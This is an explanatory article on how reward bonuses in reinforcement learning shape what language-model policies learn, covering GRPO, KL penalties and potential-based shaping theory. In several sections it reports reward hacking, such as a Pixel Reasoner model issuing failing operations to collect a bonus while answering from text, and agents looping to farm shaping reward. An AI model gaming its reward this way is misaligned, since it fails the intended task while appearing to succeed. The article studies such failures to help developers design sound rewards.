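# How reward bonuses change what a trained policy learns

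## What a shaping term is and how training responds to it

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Once a large language model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to improve its answers in areas such as mathematics, coding and search. The score usually reflects the result the developer wants, like a correct answer. Developers often add a smaller reward for particular behaviours, such as calling a tool, reasoning for longer, or keeping to a format or tone. These additions change what the model learns, sometimes in ways the developer did not intend.

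A shaping term is any reward or penalty that a developer adds to the task reward to steer learning. For example, a model that answers questions and can call a tool, such as a search engine, before answering might receive a task reward of 1 for a correct answer and a shaping term of 0.2 for calling the tool. A correct answer then scores 1.2 with a tool call and 1 without, while a wrong answer scores 0.2 with a call and 0 without. The model here is the policy, the rule that gives each possible answer a probability in each situation.

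Presumably the developer wants the model to search when searching helps, but the reward includes a bonus for searching on every question, even "What is two plus two?". This mismatch between the training reward and what the developer wants is called reward misspecification. It may do little harm, but it makes reward hacking possible, in which a policy scores well on the training reward while failing at the intended task. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a case of reward hacking in *Pixel Reasoner*, where they gave a model a bonus for zooming into images and selecting video frames. One variant, which had seen no examples of recovery from a failed operation, issued more and more operations that failed. It ignored the results and worked out the answer from text alone, so it received both the bonus and the task reward.

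### The training loop

Many of the experiments on language models use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Each round begins with a batch of prompts. For every prompt the current policy writes several answers, 64 in the original work. Because the model picks its words partly at random, the answers differ: some call the tool and some do not. A program or a second model scores each answer. The trainer then computes an advantage for each one, a number for how much better it scored than a baseline. In GRPO the baseline comes from the other answers to the same prompt:

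$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. This step is called group normalisation. The trainer then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule keeps a single update from moving the probabilities too far. The updated policy writes new answers, and the round repeats.

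Suppose four answers to one question earn rewards of 1.2 (correct, with the tool), 1 (correct, without it), 0.2 (wrong, with the tool) and 0 (wrong, without it). Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation is about 0.51, so the advantages are +1.18, +0.78, −0.78 and −1.18. Without the bonus, the advantages would be +1 for both correct answers and −1 for both wrong ones. The bonus therefore strengthens the push towards the correct answer that used the tool and weakens the push towards the correct answer that did not.

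In the basic form of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage, so the update does not single out the steps that earned the reward. If a model makes a pointless search and then answers correctly from memory, training reinforces the search along with the rest of the answer. Over many samples, these accidental effects tend to cancel out, but the effect of a search bonus does not, because it always pushes the model toward searching.

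The formula also implies that a group whose answers all score alike has no effect through the advantages. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) states that the update depends on the spread of rewards within a group, however many of the answers were wrong. When the answers are all wrong or all correct, a tool bonus can restore some spread. Their rewards then differ only by the bonus, and dividing by a small standard deviation can turn even a small bonus into a large advantage.

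Many training objectives also include a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from the model it started from. The initials stand for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In a survey of the field, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

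where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty becomes very large when the policy favours answers that the starting model would almost never give. That discourages the degenerate text with which a policy can sometimes fool a scoring model.

The penalty also limits the effect of bonuses. Suppose the starting model calls the tool in 5% of its answers, and raising this to 95% would change nothing else, including accuracy. The rise would add 0.18 in bonuses and produce a divergence of about 2.65. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the penalty is less than 0.03, so the rise gives a large net gain. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.26, which is more than the added bonuses, so only a smaller rise would give a net gain.

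The strength of the KL penalty varies between training runs, and some runs have no KL penalty to keep a bonus in check. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to zoom into images, set it to zero. Wang and colleagues report that the developers of two later models, OLMo 3 and Magistral, dropped the KL term and also stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation.

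### Why developers add bonuses

One reason to add a shaping term is that the task reward can be too rare to learn from. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that usually only the final answer is scored, and that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, about 1% of its attempts succeed. A group of 16 attempts will contain no success roughly five times in six. When that happens, the task reward alone gives the model no direction for improvement, but a reward for partial progress does.

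*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) reports this problem in pilot runs of a tool-using agent. The model learned to make valid tool calls well before it could reliably pick the right tools. In the meantime, the main measure, which compared the model's calls with those in a reference solution, gave too sparse a signal. The paper therefore added a bonus for calling tools whose names appeared in the reference solution.

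Another reason is that a useful behaviour may die out before the model has learned to do it well. Su and colleagues first showed their model examples of how to use its visual operations, then trained it with a reward for correctness only. The share of answers that used an operation fell from about 0.55 to 0 within 240 updates. They call this a learning trap and give two causes. The model was not yet good at using the new operations, so answers that used them tended to score worse than answers reasoned out in text. Many of the training questions could also be answered without a visual operation, so the model could answer them without getting better at using the operations.

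To fix this, they measured the share of answers to each question that used a visual operation, and gave a bonus for using one only when that share was below a target. The bonus was larger the further the share was below the target, so it faded as use increased. Use of visual operations dipped over the first 50 updates, stayed level for about 150, and then climbed to around 80%.

*ToolVision* (Mao, Sun et al., 2026) reports a similar collapse in a model with a wider set of visual tools. Without a tool-specific reward, tool calls fell to zero while the total reward kept rising, so the reward curve alone would not have revealed the collapse. A model that answers well without tools has no need to call them, so the argument for a bonus depends on showing that the model stopped using them too early.

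Yang and colleagues list other uses of shaping terms, such as rewards for response length, format, style, grammar and step-by-step progress. They warn that each added component gives the policy something new to exploit, and suggest that developers design shaping and safeguards against reward hacking together.

### Three things a bonus can depend on

Researchers often use the word "conditional" for bonuses that can differ in an important way. A bonus may depend on the outcome, on the example, or on the prompt or setting.

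The 0.2 in the opening case depends on none of these. It is a blanket bonus, available on every training example whether or not the behaviour helps there.

Suppose the developer now gives the 0.2 only when the final answer is also correct. This is an outcome-gated bonus. Zheng and colleagues used one, which they called conditional. They scored every answer for accuracy and formatting, and added a tool reward only if the answer was correct and the model had zoomed in at least once.

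In the tool case, let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $s$ be 1 if the model searched and 0 if it did not. The original reward was $c + 0.2s$, and the gated one is $c + 0.2cs$. A wrong answer with a search now scores 0 instead of 0.2, so the model no longer gains from searching and then guessing.

However, the gate doesn't remove the incentive to search on questions the model can answer without searching. A correct answer to one of these questions still scores 1.2 with a search and 1 without, so an outcome-gated bonus can still be a blanket bonus. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) applied the *DeepEyes* bonus to a model that called a tool in about 20% of its answers. The share rose to 100%, but the extra tool use brought only marginal gains.

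A need-conditioned bonus rewards a behaviour only on examples where someone has measured or judged that the behaviour helps. In the tool case, the developer would give a bonus for searching when the question is about last week's election result, but not when it asks for two plus two.

Mao and colleagues set such a bonus by measuring which questions the model answered better with tools. Before reinforcement learning began, they sampled 16 answers to each question with tools switched off, and kept the questions the model got right at most eight times as candidates. They then sampled eight more answers to each candidate with tools available but optional. They gave a question a bonus weight of 0.5 if at least two of those eight answers were correct with a tool and at most one was correct without, and a weight of 0.2 if exactly one was correct with a tool. They also added questions that the model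 had answered correctly 9 to 15 times out of 16 without tools, with a weight of 0. The final training set held 8,460 questions with a weight of 0.5, 6,481 with 0.2 and 9,980 with 0.

The comparison matters because a question's difficulty is a poor guide to whether the model needs a tool. A question may be hard because the model lacks a tool, or because the model cannot solve it even with its tools. Need also depends on the model, since a stronger one may read small print in an image that a weaker one has to pass to a text-recognition tool. Mao and colleagues measured only once, on a frozen copy of the model, so the weights could not reflect later changes in the trained model's abilities. Their bonus was also outcome-gated, requiring a correct answer and no tool call that ended in an error.

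A prompt-scoped reward applies only under a certain prompt or setting. The developer in the tool case might reward searches only when the user has switched on a "research mode". The developer chooses the setting based on where they want the behaviour, but the bonus may still apply to questions in that setting for which a search is useless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a real case. While training a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, the company unknowingly gave especially high rewards to metaphors involving creatures. Goblins and gremlins became increasingly common in its models' answers, and the habit also appeared in early tests of GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool.

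| Bonus in the tool case | What earns the 0.2 | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket, with no gate | A tool call | Every question |
| Blanket and outcome-gated | A tool call and a correct answer | Every question |
| Need-conditioned | A tool call, with or without an outcome gate | Questions where the tool helps |
| Prompt-scoped | A tool call, with or without an outcome gate | Questions asked under the chosen prompt or setting |

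### What the reward favours and what training produces

The policy that would score highest under a shaped reward is easily confused with the policy that a particular training run produces. A proof about the highest-scoring policy can leave open which policy training will produce. For example, potential-based shaping adds to the reward the discounted change in a score assigned to each state. This leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can still alter how quickly training finds that policy, or whether it does so in the time available.

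In *Pixel Reasoner*, training with a reward for correctness alone eliminated visual operations, even though that reward does not penalise them and favours them wherever they lead to more correct answers. The model trained with the fading bonus scored 84.3% on V\*, a test of fine detail in large images, against 81.1% for the model trained without it, and it also scored higher on the three other benchmarks. The correctness-only run had apparently settled on a policy that was not the best one even by its own reward, though the evidence comes from test scores and not from the training reward.

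What a policy learns also depends on the behaviour it starts with, so a behaviour can persist after the bonus that produced it is removed. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the first stage of training rewarded tool use and the second gave no tool bonus. In the second stage, the model still made around three to five tool calls per question, while a model trained only for accuracy stayed near one.

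Theory can establish exactly which policies a reward favours in every task that meets its assumptions. It is much less useful for predicting which policy a large neural network will have learned after a few hundred updates.

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a bonus because researchers train copies of one model and change only the reward. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) compared training without a tool, training with a tool and a reward for correctness, and training with the tool, that reward and a further 0.1 for correct answers that called the tool. All three had the same training budget and tests. The bonus increased both the gains and the harm from calling the tool. Such experiments mostly use small models and a few tools, so the size of an effect may not carry over to other systems.

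Developers' reports cover the models that people use, and can reveal effects that nobody thought to test for. They are weaker evidence of what caused those effects, because the developer decides what to publish and a released model reflects many rewards at once. OpenAI describes the Nerdy training as one of many small incentives that shape its models' behaviour. Measuring how much that incentive contributed would require a second training run, identical except for that reward.

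## Which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The agent earned the bonus on the part of each circle that took it towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest, so it could keep collecting reward without ever arriving.

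Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a bicycle on a line of four positions, with the goal just past the last one. Each move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal between two positions, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still earns −1, so going forward and back again adds 1 to the total reward. A bicycle that starts at the far end and goes straight to the goal earns 106. If it first goes forward and back a thousand times, it earns 1,106, and there is no limit on the number of repetitions.

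This example counts later rewards as fully as early ones. Most reinforcement learning problems include a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward $k$ steps from now by $\gamma^k$. Discounting can prevent the problem for some values of γ, but it doesn't remove the cause. With γ at 0.99, riding straight to the goal is worth about 103 and going back and forth forever about 51, so riding to the goal is better. With γ at 0.999, the values are about 106 and 501, so going back and forth is better.

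### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that lack one particular form. Their setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each next state, a reward for each move, and a discount factor. The developer picks a potential Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The shaping term for a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

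$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

By the theorem, a policy is optimal for the task reward plus $F$ exactly when it is optimal for the task reward alone. This holds for any potential, even a badly chosen one.

The proof adds up the shaping payments along a trajectory, a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \left[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

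The potential of every state between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The last state's term is zero if the episode ends in a state with zero potential. If the episode never ends, the term shrinks towards zero because $\gamma^N$ does, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected total from that state therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

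*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) uses this summing argument. Klassen presents a proof that instead uses the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the value of the state it leads to. This proof also shows that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by $\Phi(s)$, so the best action remains the best.

In the bicycle example, suitable potentials for the four positions are −9, −6, −3 and 0, with 0 at the goal. A move forward still adds 3 to the reward, but a move back now subtracts 3.

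| | Task reward | With 3 for each approach | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal from the far end | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| The same ride after one loop | 95 | 107 | 104 |

With the potential-based bonus, the loop reduces the total reward by 2, the same as without a bonus. The bonus adds 9 to the total reward of each complete ride, which is $-\Phi(s_0)$ when $s_0$ is the far end. The agent still receives an immediate reward for each step in the right direction, which was the reason for adding a bonus.

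### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a qualified converse. Any added term without the potential-based form may make a suboptimal policy the best one "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. For each such term, this happens under at least one combination of transition probabilities and task reward. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, likewise say that the form is necessary when one knows nothing about how actions change the state.

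A bonus that is not potential-based can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task. For example, with γ at 0.99, riding straight to the goal remains the best policy under the bonus of 3 for each approach. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) extends the original result by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. A developer who knows the task well enough may therefore find a safe bonus that is not potential-based, but has to check it for that task, whereas a potential-based bonus needs no such check.

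Harutyunyan and colleagues give an example where the damage from an unsafe bonus is hard to see. The task is to keep a pole upright on a moving cart for as long as possible, and the bonus pays for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leans. An agent that repeatedly collects this bonus also keeps the pole up, so its test results look decent. But holding the pole perfectly still, which was optimal in the original task, no longer is, because it earns no bonus.

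### The end of an episode

The proof holds only if the potential is zero wherever an episode can end. Suppose there is no discount, the starting state has a potential of 0, and an episode can end at either the goal or a dead end. The goal gives a reward of 1 and has a potential of 0. The dead end gives no reward but has a potential of 2, perhaps because it is close to the goal on the map. With shaping, the total reward is 2 for ending at the dead end and 1 for reaching the goal. Setting the dead end's potential to zero makes the goal worth more again, because the agent then loses, on its last step into the dead end, any shaping reward it gained on the way.

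Müller and Kudenko (2025) stress in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the condition also applies to episodes cut off after a fixed number of steps. If it isn't met, an agent can gain extra reward by being in a high-potential state at the cutoff.

The condition also explains when adding a constant reward at every step leaves the best policy unchanged. With γ below 1, adding $c$ at every step is the same as using a potential of $c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state. In a task that never ends, this has no effect on the best policy. In a task that can end, the final state would need that same nonzero potential, but the condition requires its potential to be zero. The constant can then change the best policy, for instance by making it worthwhile to delay reaching the goal.

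### Shaping as a head start

Many reinforcement learning methods keep a Q-value for each action in each state, a running estimate of the total future reward from taking that action. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners that use Q-values. One receives potential-based shaping, while the other receives only the task reward but starts with Q-values that are higher by $\Phi(s)$. He proved that if both have the same experiences, they change their Q-values by the same amounts at every step. If they also choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, as nearly all common methods do, they behave identically.

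Potential-based shaping therefore works like a set of initial expectations. Experience gradually corrects them, so the shaping cannot change what the learner finally settles on, but a poor potential can slow learning. Wiewiora points out that when the initial values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once.

The result does not apply directly to language models trained with GRPO, because GRPO has no Q-values to initialise. Two extensions of the theorem come closer to what developers want from a bonus, because they let the potential depend on actions or change during training.

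If the potential depends on the action as well as the state, the developer can favour particular actions, such as calling a tool. But the value then shifts by $\Phi(s,a)$, which differs between actions, so the best action under the shaped reward may not be the best action for the task. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the agent has to add the potential back to its learned values before it chooses an action. A language model trained on the shaped reward samples directly from the trained policy, without this correction.

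Devlin and Kudenko let the potential change over time. If each bonus uses the potential that a state had when the agent visited it, the bonuses along a trajectory still sum to minus the first potential, and the best policy is unchanged. This holds even if the potential never converges, contrary to a published opinion that the potential must converge before the agent can. They demonstrated this with potentials that varied randomly throughout training. Wiewiora's equivalence fails here because initial values cannot reflect later changes in the potential. For a single agent that eventually converges, the difference affects only how it explores before then. When several agents learn together, shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged but can alter which one they reach.

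### Attempts to make any advice safe

Advice is often hard to express as a potential. An expert may know that moving right is usually a good idea without being able to score every position. Giving "move right" a potential of 1 in two neighbouring states doesn't work, because the difference between the potentials is zero, so following the advice earns no bonus.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to solve this by having the agent learn the potential. Alongside its ordinary values, the agent learned a second set of values from the negative of the expert's bonus and used them as a potential that changed over time. Once the second set had converged, the shaping rewards would equal the expert's bonus on average. They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start and a bonus for moving right or down. An agent that received the bonus directly got worse over time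 as it learned to collect the bonus repeatedly by moving in circles. The agent with the learned potential reached the goal sooner than one that received no bonus.

Behboudian and colleagues later found an error in the guarantee. The original argument was that if the learned potential starts at zero, it doesn't shift the values, so the agent has nothing to correct for. But the potential keeps changing, and the potential at the time of each decision shifts the values for that decision. This shift depends on the action, so it can change which action looks best. In hindsight, there was reason to doubt the guarantee, because a method that ends up giving the agent the expert's full bonus, on average, should also reproduce that bonus's incentives.

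They derived a correction that restored the guarantee, but in their experiments the corrected method no longer sped up learning, even when the advice was good. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice early in training, then reduces that bias to zero. In their tests, the agent learned faster with good advice and still reached the optimal policy when the advice was misleading. To recover from misleading advice, the agent must train for long enough after the bias reaches zero.

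### Same optimum, different result

The theorem concerns only the best policy, and Müller and Kudenko show that a lot can go wrong before training reaches it. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid, and they gave it what should have been the ideal potential, the true value of every state under the best policy. With this potential, every optimal move earns a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other move earns less, so the agent only has to find the moves that earn zero.

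The best policy was the same in every run, but the agent's initial Q-values affected whether it converged within 100,000 training steps. It failed to do so when they all started at 1 or at −1. Starting at 1 makes every untried action look better than the ones already tried, so the agent has to test them all, possibly several times. Starting at −1 makes even a bad move turn out better than expected, so the agent tends to repeat whichever one it tried first. When the Q-values started at zero, the agent converged quickly, though its performance took many more steps to stabilise.

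Discounting can also make the shaping term negative when the agent makes a small improvement. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent moves from a state with a potential of 50 to one with 50.4. The shaping term is 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1, so the agent is penalized for making progress. Later shaping rewards make up for this in the total, but the penalty discourages the move for a learner that has seen only this move. Experiments are therefore needed to judge how useful potential-based shaping is in practice. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares it with direct rewards for robot locomotion.

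### One prompt, one answer

Many language models train on prompts that they answer once. In the terms of the theorem, the prompt $x$ is the starting state, the whole answer $y$ is a single action, and the episode then ends. The final potential has to be zero, so the shaping term is

$$F = \gamma \cdot 0 - \Phi(x) = -\Phi(x)$$

This bonus is the same for every answer to the prompt. Under GRPO, subtracting the group's mean reward removes it, and the standard deviation doesn't change. If four answers have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the potential is −0.3, each answer gains 0.3. The rewards become 1.3, 1.3, 0.3 and 0.3, but the advantages are still +1, +1, −1 and −1. The best policy also stays the same with a KL penalty, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change which policy scores highest.

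In this kind of training, potential-based shaping does no harm but has no benefit. If a developer used it to give larger rewards on hard prompts than on easy ones, the model would learn exactly what it would have learned without it.

The guarantee therefore does not cover any bonus that favors one answer to a prompt over another. If a search earns 0.2, the term would have to equal 0.2 for an answer that searched and 0 for one that did not, but $-\Phi(x)$ has only one value for each prompt. Outcome-gated bonuses are excluded for the same reason, as are need-conditioned and prompt-scoped bonuses on the prompts where they apply. These bonuses can still be harmless. If searching is the only way to answer a question correctly, for example, a bonus for searching favors the same answers as the task reward. But without the guarantee, the developer needs an argument, specific to the task, that the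 bonus leaves the best policy unchanged.

The theorem also leaves little room for bonuses in models that work in several steps, for example by searching, reading the results and searching again. Here the state is the entire text so far, and because text only accumulates, the model never returns to an earlier state. With no discount, any series of bonuses can then be written as changes in a potential, defined as the total bonus collected so far. But this potential fails the theorem's condition on the ending unless the whole total is subtracted from the reward when the model finishes.

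Suppose finding the right document raises the potential from 0 to 0.3, and finding the right passage raises it to 0.6. The model gets a bonus of 0.3 at each of these steps and a penalty of 0.6 when it submits its answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Basic GRPO adds up the bonuses and the penalty, which total zero, and gives every token the same advantage, so they have no effect. They could help a method that learns from each step's reward and an estimate of future reward, because it can respond to the early bonuses before its estimates are accurate.

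### A reward for improving code

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for progress in programming. The model writes a program, sees one of the tests it failed, and tries again. To reduce the computation needed for training, COBALT first has a reference model produce attempts of up to three turns, then cuts these into partial histories. The model in training reads one partial history and writes only the next program. It does this 16 times for each history, and GRPO compares the results.

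Part of the reward depends on how the new program compares with the best earlier one. If the new program passes a share $p$ of the tests and the best earlier program passed a share $b$, the improvement reward is

$$0.1\,(p - b)$$

This formula avoids the problem in the bicycle example. Suppose the best program so far passes 80% of the tests. A new version that passes 40% lowers the model's reward by 0.04, and repairing it to pass 80% again adds nothing. If the formula had rewarded every improvement over the previous version and ignored losses, the model could have gained 0.04 each time it broke and repaired its program.

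The improvement reward falls outside the guarantee, even though its formula also resembles a change in potential, with the potential equal to 0.1 times the best pass rate so far. Each training episode ends after one program, so the final potential would have to be zero. The theorem therefore covers only the second part of the formula, the deduction for the best earlier program, which is the same for all 16 samples. The first part, 0.1 times the new program's pass rate, gives more reward to samples with higher pass rates, and no later deduction cancels it.

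Group normalisation then removes most of what made the bonus a reward for improvement. A program that passes 90% of the tests scores 0.03 more than one that passes 60%, whether the best earlier program passed 10% or 80%, so the bonus is now essentially a small reward for the pass rate itself.

The full reward limits the harm this can do. Its largest part gives 1 to a program that passes every test, 0.2 to one that passes at least half, 0 to one that passes some but fewer than half, and −0.1 to one that passes none. Another part rewards a valid format and longer reasoning, and Chen and colleagues clip the total to between −1 and 1. A fully correct program in a valid format already earns the maximum, so the improvement reward adds nothing to it and only affects how incorrect programs are ranked.

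It can still affect how much risk is worth taking. Suppose the model can either write a program that is certain to pass 90% of the tests or try a riskier approach that will pass all of them or none. Assume the best earlier program passed half the tests, and ignore the format reward. The table gives the chance of success above which the risky approach has the higher expected reward.

| Reward | Chance of success needed |
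|---|---|
| 1 for a fully correct program, otherwise 0 | Anything above 0% |
| Chen and colleagues' stages | 27% |
| The stages plus the improvement reward | 34% |
| The pass rate itself | 90% |

The last row fits what Chen and colleagues saw in preliminary studies. When they used the pass rate directly as the correctness reward, their models learned to keep producing partially correct programs, so they switched to stages. The improvement reward brings back a little of that incentive, at a tenth of the weight.

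With the complete method, one 8-billion-parameter model went from solving 22.7% to 31.7% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, and another went from 32.3% to 38.5%. These gains come from the whole training recipe, so they do not show whether the improvement reward helped, or whether a reward for full correctness alone would have done better.

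## How a bonus shifts the best policy and the training update

The guarantee of potential-based shaping does not apply to a bonus that favours one answer to a prompt over another, so a developer has to check such a bonus task by task. The check can start with a single question. Let $p_1$ be the chance of a correct answer when the model uses the rewarded behaviour, $p_0$ the chance when it does not, and $b$ the bonus for using it. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

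### Break-even points

With an ungated bonus, using the behaviour earns $p_1 + b$ on average and leaving it out earns $p_0$. The behaviour therefore pays when

$$p_1 > p_0 - b$$

If the bonus also requires a correct answer, the behaviour earns $1 + b$ with probability $p_1$ and nothing otherwise. It then pays when

$$p_1(1+b) > p_0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p_1 > \frac{p_0}{1+b}$$

The table gives the accuracy above which the behaviour pays when $b$ is 0.2.

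| Accuracy without the behaviour | Ungated bonus | Outcome-gated bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | Pays at any accuracy | 0.08 |

An ungated bonus of 0.2, given whether or not the answer is correct, adds as much expected reward on each question as a 20-percentage-point gain in accuracy. If the model gets a question right only 10% of the time, the behaviour that earns the bonus increases expected reward even if it makes every answer to that question wrong.

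The gate changes this fixed number of points into a fixed proportion, one sixth of the accuracy the model would otherwise have. That is less than 2 points at 10% accuracy, about 8 at 50% and 15 at 90%. Gating on correctness therefore protects accuracy least on questions the model already answers well. The behaviour also can't improve accuracy much on those questions, since a model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points.

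Suppose searching lowers accuracy on an easy question from 90% to 76%, perhaps because some of the results are misleading. With the gated bonus, the average reward is 0.912 for searching and 0.9 for answering directly. Expected reward rises steadily with how often the policy searches, so the best policy searches every time, which adds 0.012 to the average reward and lowers accuracy by 14 percentage points. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes trained policies' tendency to settle on a few outcomes to the expected-reward objective itself.

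These break-even points apply when the behaviour carries no penalty of its own, the policy can choose separately for each question, and both accuracies stay fixed. Training usually changes the accuracies, so a bonus that is harmless early in a run can become harmful later.

### Paying only where the behaviour helps

A need-conditioned bonus removes the incentive to use the behaviour on questions where it does not help. On questions without the bonus, the behaviour increases expected reward only when $p_1 > p_0$, as under the task reward. On questions with the bonus, $p_1$ already exceeds $p_0$ if the developer has judged the need correctly, so the behaviour was already the better choice. If the developer judges every question correctly, the bonus therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, with or without a gate, even though it is not potential-based. The bonus is useful because it helps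 training find that policy.

If the developer wrongly marks a question as needing the behaviour, the thresholds in the table apply to it again. Such errors are easy to make from a few samples. Mao and colleagues judged whether a tool helped from eight answers to each question. If the model uses the tool half the time on a question and is right 30% of the time with or without it, their rule would still give that question the full weight about one time in four, by chance alone.

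The harm from such errors depends on whether the model can distinguish the mislabelled questions from the rest. Suppose 10% of the questions that need no search carry a bonus of 0.2 by mistake. If the model cannot distinguish them, it learns from the average bonus of 0.02, and searching raises its expected reward only if it lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. But if the mistakes follow a pattern, such as affecting every question that contains a date, the model can learn the pattern, and the full 0.2 bonus applies to those questions.

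The developer can also mistakenly leave the bonus off a question where the behaviour would help. The best policy still uses the behaviour on that question because doing so earns more task reward, but the policy being trained has to learn this without the bonus.

### What a KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty, the best policy is no longer all or nothing. For one prompt, the objective is to choose the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

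$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution by adding a term that keeps the probabilities summing to 1 and setting the derivative for each answer to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Since $\lambda$ is the same for every answer, rearranging gives

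$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the starting model. A bonus may therefore be the only thing that changes the relative odds of correct answers to the same question.

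An ungated bonus multiplies the weight of every answer that uses the behaviour by $e^{b/\beta}$ and leaves the other weights alone. The odds of the behaviour are the probability of using it divided by the probability of not using it, so

$$\text{odds with the bonus} = e^{b/\beta} \times \text{odds without the bonus}$$

The bonus multiplies the odds of the behaviour by the same factor on every prompt, whether the behaviour helps, hurts or makes no difference. With $b = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. Suppose the starting model has a habit in 10% of its answers and the habit doesn't affect accuracy. Without a bonus, the best policy keeps it at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. The bonus raises the odds to about 0.82, so the habit appears in about 45% of answers.

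To see the effect on a harmful habit, suppose training can change how often the model uses the behaviour but not its accuracy with or without it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the same form of optimum for a choice between actions valued by their expected reward. Here it multiplies the starting odds by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{p_1 - p_0 + b}{\beta}\right)$$

The odds rise exactly when $p_1 > p_0 - b$, the break-even condition for an ungated bonus. If the habit lowers accuracy from 90% to 70%, its share falls from 10% to about 1.5%, compared with 0.2% without the bonus.

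For an outcome-gated bonus, $p_1 b$ replaces $b$ in this formula, because the model receives the bonus only when it is right. A habit that the model shows 10% of the time, and that makes no difference to accuracy, rises to 23% if the model is right half the time and to 40% if it is right 90% of the time. The gate therefore limits this increase less as training makes the model more accurate.

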